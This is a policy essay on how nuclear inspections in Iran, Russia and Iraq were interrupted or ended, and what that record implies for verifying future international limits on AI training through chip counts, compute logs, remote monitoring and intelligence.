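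Inspectors could still inspect Iran's declared enrichment plants. They visited Fordow on 10 June 2025 and a pilot plant at Natanz the next day. On 13 June, when they had planned to examine a new plant at Isfahan, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

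The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that, and the other 8 kilograms was an estimate. By an IAEA measure, the 440.9 kilograms would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The agency and Western governments believed that most of it had survived the bombing.

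Attempts to restore access failed repeatedly:

- In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. Iran terminated the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on its uranium.
- By that month, inspectors had visited some of the 13 facilities that the attacks had missed but none of the seven they had hit, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025).
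- The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. It returned in early June, but only to the Bushehr power plant.
- Later in June, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. Grossi said the deal required access for inspectors. Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

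The sites were still closed in November. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that Grossi told the board his inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. By then the agency was asking Iran only for "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

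Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations" while threats continued (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)). Russia, which had closed its own bases to American inspectors, supported Iran. Its envoy to the IAEA said in September that inspectors could not return while the United States was threatening Iran, according to *IAEA inspectors cannot return to Iran amid US threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out, and that Iran had no right to suspend its obligations (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). Both points can be correct, because Iran's stated concern was another attack rather than safety hazards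 at the sites, such as radiation or rubble.

### Which gaps a later count can close

Inspectors maintain continuity of knowledge by making occasional counts and covering the time in between with measures such as seals, cameras, notifications or a monitor at a factory gate. If that coverage stops, the next count shows only what is there on the day, not what arrived or left in the meantime.

This kind of gap matters less when inspectors know roughly what they should find. If Iran presented all its containers of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, inspectors could weigh them, measure the enrichment and compare the total with the known stockpile of 440.9 kilograms. A close match would largely settle what had happened to that stockpile.

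A shortfall would be much harder to interpret. Inspectors would have to work out whether the bombing had destroyed or buried the missing uranium, or whether Iran had moved it. Satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored highly enriched uranium, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried. If inspectors found 90 per cent of the material, the missing 44 kilograms would still be enough for about one weapon.

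Inspectors have no reliable total for Iran's centrifuges to compare with a new count. Iran had more than 20,000 installed at its three main enrichment plants before the attacks, but since February 2021 the IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make them. Even if Iran displayed every centrifuge it said had survived, inspectors could not tell whether it had others. This would also make any recount of the uranium less reliable, because hidden centrifuges could have enriched more.

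The same distinction applies to Russia's missiles:

| What inspectors want to know | When they last had good records | What a new count could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Iraq had revived its nuclear programme | 1998 | Almost everything, and did so in 2003 |
| Iran's 60 per cent uranium | June 2025 | The fate of the stockpile, if nearly all of it turns up |
| Iran's centrifuges and their parts | February 2021 | Only how many Iran chooses to show |
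| Warheads on Russia's deployed missiles | Inspections to early 2020; data to September 2022 | The present number, to the extent that spot checks can |
| Russia's stored mobile missiles | Monitors at Votkinsk to December 2009; notifications to February 2023 | Only how many Russia declares |

New inspections in Russia could therefore establish a baseline for its deployed forces even after a long gap in inspections. They could not show whether Russia had exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, as the State Department suspected, because crews could have removed any extra warheads since then. Russian loading records might help if they were accurate and Russia was willing to share them.

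### The INF Treaty and the missile nobody could inspect

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the INF Treaty banned. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied breaking the treaty and for several years said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

American inspectors had made their last INF visit 13 years before the accusation. The treaty's 13 years of inspections were a sensible safeguard against secret production of the SS-20, but they offered no protection against a new missile design.

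Continuing the old inspections would probably not have exposed the 9M729. They covered bases and plants connected with the missiles of the 1980s, and the X-ray machine at Votkinsk was meant to detect a much larger ballistic missile. Inspectors would have needed the right to carry out challenge inspections, which are visits to clarify a suspicious situation. With that right, the Americans could have used US intelligence to choose a base, asked to see a launcher and measured the missile.

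Inspectors could not have determined the 9M729's range from its size alone, because range also depends on the engine, the fuel and the weight of the warhead. Russia said that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres, the lower limit of the INF Treaty's ban. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's container and launcher near Moscow, but American officials stayed away, arguing that no one could tell from a static display how far the missile flew. An inspection under agreed rules would have been more useful, because the Americans could have chosen which missile to examine and compared it with a shorter-range one that the treaty allowed.

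Russia might have refused a challenge inspection. A refusal would have given the United States a second, simpler violation to cite without revealing how it knew about the missile tests, though it would not have proved that the missile was illegal. For several years Washington published few details of its evidence, which made it harder to persuade allies.

Governments can also agree to visits that no treaty provides for. The Arms Control Association notes that in the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union visited some of each other's radar stations to settle doubts about compliance, and an American team looked at suspected submarine tunnels in the Soviet Union. Such visits depend on the host wanting to show that it is complying. By 2014 Russia was making its own accusations about American missile defence launchers in Europe, so an exchange of visits could have helped both sides.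 They never agreed on one.

After 2001, a few challenge inspections each year would have cost little compared with the full schedule. They might have forced the dispute into the open earlier, when Russia had made fewer of the missiles and could have given them up more easily, though inspections alone would not have settled it.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation for why governments so rarely accept inspectors. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that the inspecting side could use the information to attack or outbuild that country. If no level of access does both, the two sides cannot make a deal, even if both would benefit from one.

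The first requirement sets a minimum chance of catching a cheat. In their model, one country can secretly build weapons and the other monitors it. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the country will keep to the deal if

[*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)] × *S* ≥ *q* × *G* − *k*

Here *q* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *p* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for complying, *G* is the value of the new weapons and *k* is the cost of building them. The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose, since the reward ends if the effort succeeds and the weapons become known, or if the other side detects the effort first. The right side is what the state can expect to gain.

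Suppose that a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success, the reward is worth 10 units and the weapons cost 1 unit. The monitoring side needs at least an 11 per cent chance of detecting the effort if the weapons would be worth 30 units, and at least a 33 per cent chance if they would be worth 50. A country close to a decisive weapon therefore needs much closer watching than one that could gain only a small advantage.

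The second requirement limits how much access inspectors can have. The more they see, the better their side would do in a later war or arms race. Beyond some point, that side would rather exploit its advantage than keep the deal, so the inspected side will refuse to allow that much access. A deal is possible only if detecting violations requires less access than this limit.

If satellites and spies can provide enough information to verify a treaty, the two sides can do without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman give the example of the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited battleships without inspections because nobody could build one in secret. The same governments failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections, and Britain was afraid that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had in reserve.

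The INF Treaty became possible when negotiators found a less revealing way to inspect. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials had come to see their own proposal for inspections anywhere, at any time, as too dangerous to accept. A sensor at a single Soviet plant could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals kept secrets more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

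The theory fits Iran well. To account for its uranium, Iran would have to tell inspectors where the uranium is, and Israel and the United States might then bomb those sites. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the problem by reporting only whether a country was complying. But the inspected country must trust the inspectorate to keep secrets, and the CIA's use of UNSCOM gave governments a reason not to. Iran still keeps out the IAEA, which is such an inspectorate.

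Iraq supports the theory less clearly than Coe and Vaynman claim. They argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. In 2003, however, Iraq cooperated extensively, and the United States invaded anyway. They could fairly reply that three months of cooperation under threat was not the permanent, intrusive monitoring Washington would have needed, since Iraq did hope to restart its programmes. But some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found, which a theory about information cannot fully explain.

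### Does the trade-off explain Russia in 2022 and 2023?

In February 2023, Putin implied that American inspectors could learn something at a bomber base that would help Ukraine hit it. If so, Russia could safely allow far less access by then than in 2020.

The timing weakens this explanation. Russia closed its sites in August 2022, when its official complaints were about flights, visas and the pandemic. Ukraine did not strike the bomber bases until December. Russia may have foreseen such attacks, but it was evidently unwilling to host American inspectors before any had occurred.

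Inspectors would also have added little to what the United States already knew about the bases from satellites and earlier data exchanges. Saddam faced a much more severe trade-off, because inspectors could have learned things about his security that satellites could not detect. Self-protection also does not easily explain Russia's choice of what data to stop sending in 2023. Notifications of individual missiles' locations might have helped an enemy, but it is difficult to see how the total number of deployed warheads could have helped Ukraine.

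The theory better explains what Russia kept. Russia promised to observe the central limits without admitting inspectors, and in September 2025 it offered another year on the same terms. This arrangement restrained American forces at almost no risk to Russia's own secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, it is a deal that relies on each side's own intelligence. Both governments accepted such a deal in practice from 2023 to 2026, although the United States was less sure about warheads than about launchers.

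The trade-off probably made Russia more determined to keep inspectors out, but it was not the original reason. In August 2022, American intelligence analysts thought Russia's motive was political, and that it was mainly angry about Western support for Ukraine.

Iraq's case is also a reason to be cautious in interpreting Russia's refusal of inspections. American officials took Saddam's obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, although some of their analysts thought he might be protecting himself. If inspections are dangerous for the host, even a country that is complying may refuse them.

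### Political relations and habit

A simpler view is that inspectors' access depends on political relations. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the technical design of verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. That describes US–Russian relations since 2022 better than the trade-off does, because better procedures for inspecting silos would not have helped while Moscow was demanding that Washington change its policy on Ukraine.

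But good relations do not always bring more inspection. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification rules of its own, and both governments were trying to improve relations when the Americans left Votkinsk in 2009. One reason, according to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), is that as Russia seemed less threatening in the 1990s, many American supporters of binding treaties decided that joint projects and voluntary openness would reduce nuclear dangers faster. Inspections can also continue when relations are bad, as New START visits did for six years after Russia annexed Crimea. An article in War on the Rocks finds that countries have made arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

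A more recent theory, from Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, accounts for both patterns. Vaynman argues that uncertainty about the other side makes governments want monitoring. If they are confident that a rival will cooperate, they can save the cost of inspections, and if they are confident that it will cheat, they make no deal. If they are unsure, they may risk an agreement, but only with enough monitoring to protect them if they have misjudged the rival. Political upheaval in the other country often creates this uncertainty. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were studying how far scandal and election losses had weakened Reagan, and in September 1987 American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

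By 2022 each side had much less doubt about the other's intentions. Washington regarded Russia as an aggressor, and Moscow believed that Washington wanted to defeat it. On this view, a change of leadership could create an opening for inspections even if the new leader's intentions were unclear. Trump's return to office in 2025 was such a change, but Russia's offer that September included no monitoring. One case is not enough to reject the theory, which is better at explaining why governments make agreements than why they abandon them.

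Habit may matter as well. Once visits are routine, stopping them attracts attention, and both governments have staff whose job is to make them work. This could explain why New START inspections survived the Crimea crisis but did not restart after the pandemic. Kelley describes a similar loss at the IAEA, which has a legal right to demand special inspections at places a country has not declared. The agency has used that right only twice, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and he thinks it has forfeited the right in practice. Demanding a special inspection would now cause a crisis, so the agency asks for voluntary "transparency visits" instead.

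A long record of inspections does little to stop a government from refusing them when it has a strong reason to. IAEA inspectors had been visiting Tehran's research reactor for decades, and the bombing in June 2025 did not hit it, but in November 2026 Iran was keeping inspectors out of the reactor too.

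## What the loss of inspections means for agreements on AI

Researchers who propose international limits on AI often borrow from nuclear arms control, where governments also had to check on rivals that might cheat. They cite START I, the INF Treaty and the IAEA as evidence that such checks are possible. The record since 2009 is a harder test of their proposals, because it shows that a government can shut inspectors out and that the other side can do little about it.

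### What inspectors would check

Developers train an AI model by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips. The largest training runs use thousands of chips for months. The chips are expensive and few companies make them, so most proposals for verifying agreements on AI treat them as physical objects that inspectors can find and count, much as START I treated missiles.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. This would locate the chips once and then keep them under watch, as START I did with mobile missiles. They argue that such access can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet. They also say that effective verification has helped bring about past agreements.

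Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work without the others. One uses security features built into the chips to log their activity. Two use outside devices, with one tapping the data that passes between chips and the other using sensors to measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The paper cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as a precedent for a shared danger pushing rivals to cooperate quickly.

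Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA, with trial inspections of data centres as the last of five phases. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring features. Belfield names New START as one source of inspiration, but expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, which means inspectors would visit the countries least likely to refuse them.

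*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into declared facilities. Each country would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously.

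The draft treaty cites as precedents START I's "hundreds of on-site inspections", the weighing and X-raying of vehicles under the INF Treaty, and the IAEA's 1,400 surveillance cameras. It acknowledges that a precedent shows only that a measure is feasible, not that it will achieve its purpose.

The draft treaty also has detailed plans for a loss of access. If inspectors cannot confirm what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off. A country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, disable its large clusters or send them abroad. Belfield would deny advanced chips to countries that did not comply. Baker and colleagues suggest that other countries could presume a government is cheating if it refuses to cooperate, or that the agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

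An agreement on AI could sensibly treat refusing inspections as a violation, as the State Department did in January 2023 after Russia refused them. Assuming that a refusal hides something worse is riskier, since Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even after he had suspended his weapons programmes.

### What an AI agreement would have to build from nothing

New START inspectors could start from recent START I data, but no government has a comparable baseline for AI chips. The draft treaty estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so even complete sales records would not show how many chips are there. By its estimate, intelligence agencies would probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but it is unclear whether they would find those with 1,000, and clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. As with Iran's centrifuges,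 inspectors would have no reliable total to compare with their own count.

A chip baseline would also go out of date faster than a nuclear one, because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. If chip inspections stopped for as long as New START inspections did before the treaty expired, few of the chips on the last register would still be running.

Monitoring chip factories would help, for the same reason that monitors at Votkinsk did. It might be easier, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. But Russia resented the one-sided exposure at Votkinsk, and monitoring chip factories could create a similar imbalance. China would have to open the plants of its own growing chip industry, while most of the chips American companies use come from Taiwan. Chinese monitors could hardly work there without a political dispute over the island's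 status. The draft treaty suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, just as it accepts IAEA inspections without being a member of the agency.

Inspectors would also need agreed procedures, and none for AI are as settled as New START's. Baker and colleagues list basic unsolved problems, such as how to use the data passing between chips to confirm that a data centre ran only the work its owner declared. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of research.

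Some practices from nuclear inspections would carry over to AI agreements. Inspectors could choose a rack at random, as they chose a missile. Each side could test monitoring devices supplied by the other, as New START teams tested satellite receivers. Sampling would work better than it did for missiles, because one building can hold thousands of chips. If someone had tampered with 1 per cent of the racks, ten random checks would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, but 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance.

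Experienced inspectors are becoming scarce, since nobody has carried out a New START inspection since early 2020. Trials could train new inspectors before any AI treaty exists. In the 1980s, inspections of military exercises under the Stockholm Document similarly gave governments some experience before anyone visited a missile base. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, as well as exercises in which experts try to defeat the monitoring.

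The expiry of New START has also weakened nuclear arms control as a precedent for AI agreements. Two hostile powers admitted each other's inspectors for decades, and continued to do so after Russia annexed Crimea. But a government considering an AI treaty now also knows that Russia shut inspectors out for more than three years and faced few consequences, while the United States kept to the limits. The precedent was never strong for China, which has not accepted treaty limits on its strategic missiles or the inspections that would go with them.

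### How much training fits into a gap

Suppose that inspectors lose access for 90 days to a data centre with 10,000 H100s. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the data centre could perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

That is about one and a half times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The table compares it with thresholds from the proposals and from EU law.

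| Operations | What the threshold triggers | Time 10,000 chips would need | 90-day total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring and approval under the draft treaty | 42 minutes | 3,100 |
| 10^23 | The draft treaty's ban on further training of existing models | 7 hours | 310 |
| 10^24 | The draft treaty's ban on training new models | 3 days | 31 |
| 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | 29 days | 3 |
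| 10^26 | Extra government scrutiny, in Belfield's account | 290 days | 0.3 |

The draft treaty's own estimate of the time needed to reach 10^24 operations is shorter, at 1.2 days, because it assumes a faster number format and 50 per cent use.

Nuclear diplomacy worked much more slowly than this. In the 14 months between START I's expiry and New START's entry into force, Russia would have added about eight mobile missiles at its usual rate. In the same time, the data centre could have performed about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, enough to pass every threshold in the table. New START gave its commission 45 days to meet after a request, long enough for the data centre to pass the EU threshold. The draft treaty gives an accused country five days to explain itself, which is still too long because 10,000 chips could complete a banned training run in three days.

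The same gap would also become more serious over time. The draft treaty cites research showing that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a run of 3 × 10^25 operations two years from now would achieve as much as a run nine times as large today.

A gap in inspections would also leave different evidence. If Russia had dug a new silo during a gap, the silo would still be there when inspectors returned. A training run produces a file, and the chips look the same afterwards. Electricity records might show that the data centre had been busy, but not necessarily what it had been doing. Inspectors might be able to learn that from staff who were willing to talk.

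A violation of an AI agreement would also be harder to undo. A country that has loaded too many warheads can take them off again, which destroys the evidence but restores compliance. If it has trained a banned model, it can delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another. Inspectors who arrived after the training run had finished might therefore be able to do little, even if they found proof of the violation.

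### Designs meant to survive an interruption

#### Logs that inspectors could read later

If chips kept a reliable record of their own work, inspectors could examine it when they returned. Scher and Thiergart describe a version of this called compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of what the chips did, and inspectors check it by rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The owner must then show that the chip time left unexplained is too little for a violation.

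A strict limit on training would require much more complete records than a loose one. In 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent use, a training run of 10^24 operations needs about 694,000 chip-hours, or 3.2 per cent of the total. To rule out a run of that size, the owner would have to account for nearly 97 per cent of the chip-hours. With a limit of 10^25 operations, almost a third could go unexplained.

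A new count of Russia's warheads could not show whether Russia exceeded the limit in 2024, but a chip log might show whether a banned model had been trained in the past, provided that the host had kept the log intact and was willing to hand it over. However, a government that had trained such a model would have a strong reason to destroy the log, as South Africa destroyed most of its nuclear records.

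Logs would therefore be most useful after an interruption that neither side wanted, such as the pandemic. They would also help an honest government rebut false accusations. Baker and colleagues warn, however, that until the technology improves substantially, governments could probably get around monitoring built into chips or attached to them.

#### Monitoring from a distance

Remote monitoring requires much less travel than on-site inspection, so it would have worked well during the pandemic, but it is much less useful when a government decides to stop cooperating. Iran removed the IAEA's cameras in 2022, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications in 2023, although neither the cameras nor the data exchange required admitting inspectors.

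The same could happen to chips that report their own location. In one method, servers at known places send a chip a coded message and time its reply, which shows roughly how far away the chip is. A government could block the messages. The other side would know at once that cooperation had ended, but not where the chips went next.

Belfield discusses chips that need a regularly renewed digital permission to keep working. A government that cut the connection to escape monitoring would lose the use of the chips. Nuclear arms control had no equivalent, since Washington could not disable a Russian missile that it was no longer allowed to inspect.

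Remote shutdown is politically difficult because a rival that could switch off a country's data centres might do so in a crisis over something else. Baker and colleagues urge caution about monitoring tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action. But if the host country is one of those parties, it can block action against its own chips. The draft treaty allows for chips that its governing council could disable remotely, but the council acts only by consensus and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore veto the shutdown of its own data centres.

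Permission that lapses automatically avoids the veto, because a country could disable its rival's chips by doing nothing. The draft treaty mentions such licences and mutual "killswitches" as options for governments worried about withdrawal, but requires neither. Leaving them optional is probably realistic, because governments that hesitate to let an inspector look at a covered warhead are unlikely to give a rival control of their computers.

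#### Rules for an interruption

New START had few rules for what should happen if inspections stopped. The 2020 pause had no fixed end date, the treaty had no suspension clause, and Russia could exempt all its sites without saying for how long. Neither side lost anything at first by pausing, so neither had much reason to resume inspections quickly.

The draft treaty's rule that unverified chips must be switched off would change this. Switching them off would interrupt services that companies and the public depend on, so the host would want inspectors back quickly. The rule would also make a violation easier to see from outside. Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one, but they may show whether it is running at all. Ten thousand H100s use about seven megawatts, excluding cooling, and nearly all of that becomes heat.

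The rule has a gap because the draft treaty relies on inspectors, or some other approved method, to confirm that the chips stay off, and the host may have just expelled those inspectors. Satellites could replace them at the largest sites but would be much less useful at a site with 1,000 chips. A data centre that also does ordinary computing would stay warm even with its AI chips off, which is one reason to house those chips separately, as the draft treaty recommends.

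A determined government could also ignore the rule. Russia avoided New START's withdrawal procedure by announcing a suspension instead. The draft treaty's 12-month procedure likewise applies to a country that withdraws, so a country could try to avoid it by claiming only to suspend its participation. Negotiators could close this loophole by stating in the treaty that any suspension triggers the same duties as withdrawal. A government could still refuse to comply, but it would not have the legal ambiguity that Russia had.

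If everything else failed, the draft treaty would allow countries to sabotage or bomb data centres. It cites the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. That precedent is discouraging, because seventeen months later inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Bombing a data centre might delay a training run, but it could also end any chance of learning what else the country had.

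Fear of attack could also discourage honest declarations, because a register of where a country keeps its chips is also a list of targets. The same trade-off between transparency and security has kept inspectors out of Iran. The draft treaty makes this worse by requiring its technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. Iraq had a similar complaint about UNSCOM, whose inspection teams included CIA agents.

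#### Falling back on intelligence

Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of their six layers of verification and note that a country may be able to use it without anyone's permission. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort. The nuclear record supports national intelligence better than any other fallback. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it before 1988, and the United States did so again after Russia stopped sending data in 2023.

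Monitoring without inspections could rule out a large Russian breach of the limits but not a small one. Satellite images can similarly show a data centre's building, power lines and cooling equipment, as they can show a missile silo, but they can't show what the chips are calculating, just as they can't show how many warheads are under a missile's shroud.

American analysts could also draw on decades of inspections and data on Russian forces, whereas an AI treaty's baseline count of chips might be only months old when inspectors lost access. Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of as few as 5,000 chips might work together, so watching only the largest data centres would not be enough.

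Insiders may be a better source of information about AI than they were about missiles. The draft treaty puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. It would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This would not require new inspectors, and a host country could not end it by refusing visas. But a government running a secret project would choose its staff for loyalty, and Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear how effective whistleblowing would be.

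Intelligence is most useful when inspectors can visit the sites it identifies. Under the draft treaty, a country could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to admit the team within 24 hours of approval. But both the United States and China would have to approve the inspection, so each could block one on its own territory without breaking the treaty. New START's short-notice visits needed no such approval, and Russia had to break that treaty to stop them.

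### Where the nuclear analogy misleads

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. Critics of the comparison argue that AI is useful throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop it, that experts disagree about its danger, and that it changes quickly.

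Some of these differences matter less for inspections than they seem to. Private companies also made missiles, yet Soviet monitors spent years outside the Hercules plant in Utah. A finished model is digital, but Belfield points out that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. AI suppliers are also more concentrated than nuclear ones. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

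A more serious difference between nuclear and AI agreements is what inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check against an objective standard. No test can yet show in advance, to everyone's satisfaction, whether an AI model will be dangerous. A rule based on counting chips and operations avoids this problem by measuring something else, but Baker and colleagues accept that a country could obey such a rule without reducing the risk it was meant to address.

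START I also used a proxy by assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. That worked because missiles changed slowly. A limit on training operations would become less meaningful each year as developers learned to train more capable models with fewer operations, which is why the draft treaty also restricts research. Verifying those restrictions would be much harder than verifying a limit on chips. The draft treaty relies mainly on interviews, employment records and intelligence to do so, and START I offers no guide to these methods.

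The limits in the draft treaty also apply mainly to training. According to the draft, monitoring what existing models do would be much harder, and as of August 2025 they were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement looks much weaker now. If models can do a substantial share of AI research, inspectors would have to examine the everyday use of data centres as well as look for new training runs.

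Perhaps the biggest difference between nuclear and AI agreements is how much cheating they can tolerate. American officials accepted that Russia might hide some warheads under New START, because a few dozen more would not have changed the military balance. According to the draft treaty, nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. If that is right, a system that catches most violations is not good enough, and ten random checks a year would be far too few. If AI's dangers grow gradually and other countries have time to respond, the nuclear standard is more reasonable. Experts have not settled which is the case, so they do not agree on how intrusive inspections need to be.

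Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, arguing that it is useful to learn which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This defence is fair, especially as it applies to losing access. New START's inspections ended because of a pandemic, a war and a government's decision to stop admitting inspectors, not because the neutron detectors failed or the inspectors miscounted. Better technology could make inspections of AI less intrusive and interruptions less damaging, but the host would still decide whether to let inspectors in.

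### Where US–China talks stood in late 2026

The United States and China matter most to any agreement on AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Inspections under START I appealed to the Americans for the same reason. The prospect of giving Washington that insight is also a reason for Beijing to be careful about what it reveals.

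The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met on 20 September. The two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Trump and Xi then held a two-day summit in Washington, which ended without a formal agreement on AI, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI at the time, even as officials discussed them, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

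According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), Washington and Beijing planned to meet again in November to discuss the potential benefits and dangers of AI. They also agreed to open a communication channel on the subject. Neither government published any terms for verification.

The draft treaty would proceed gradually, starting with declarations and hotlines. Governments would then tell each other about data centres and large training runs, and test ways of monitoring chips before accepting binding limits. Washington and Beijing were still at the start of this process.

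The proposed incident channel most resembles the 1988 agreement under which Washington and Moscow warn each other of missile launches. In 2023, when Russia stopped nearly every other exchange, it promised to keep giving those warnings, probably because they reduce the risk of an accidental war and reveal very little. An AI incident channel could last for the same reasons, but neither government would learn how many chips the other had or what they were being used for.
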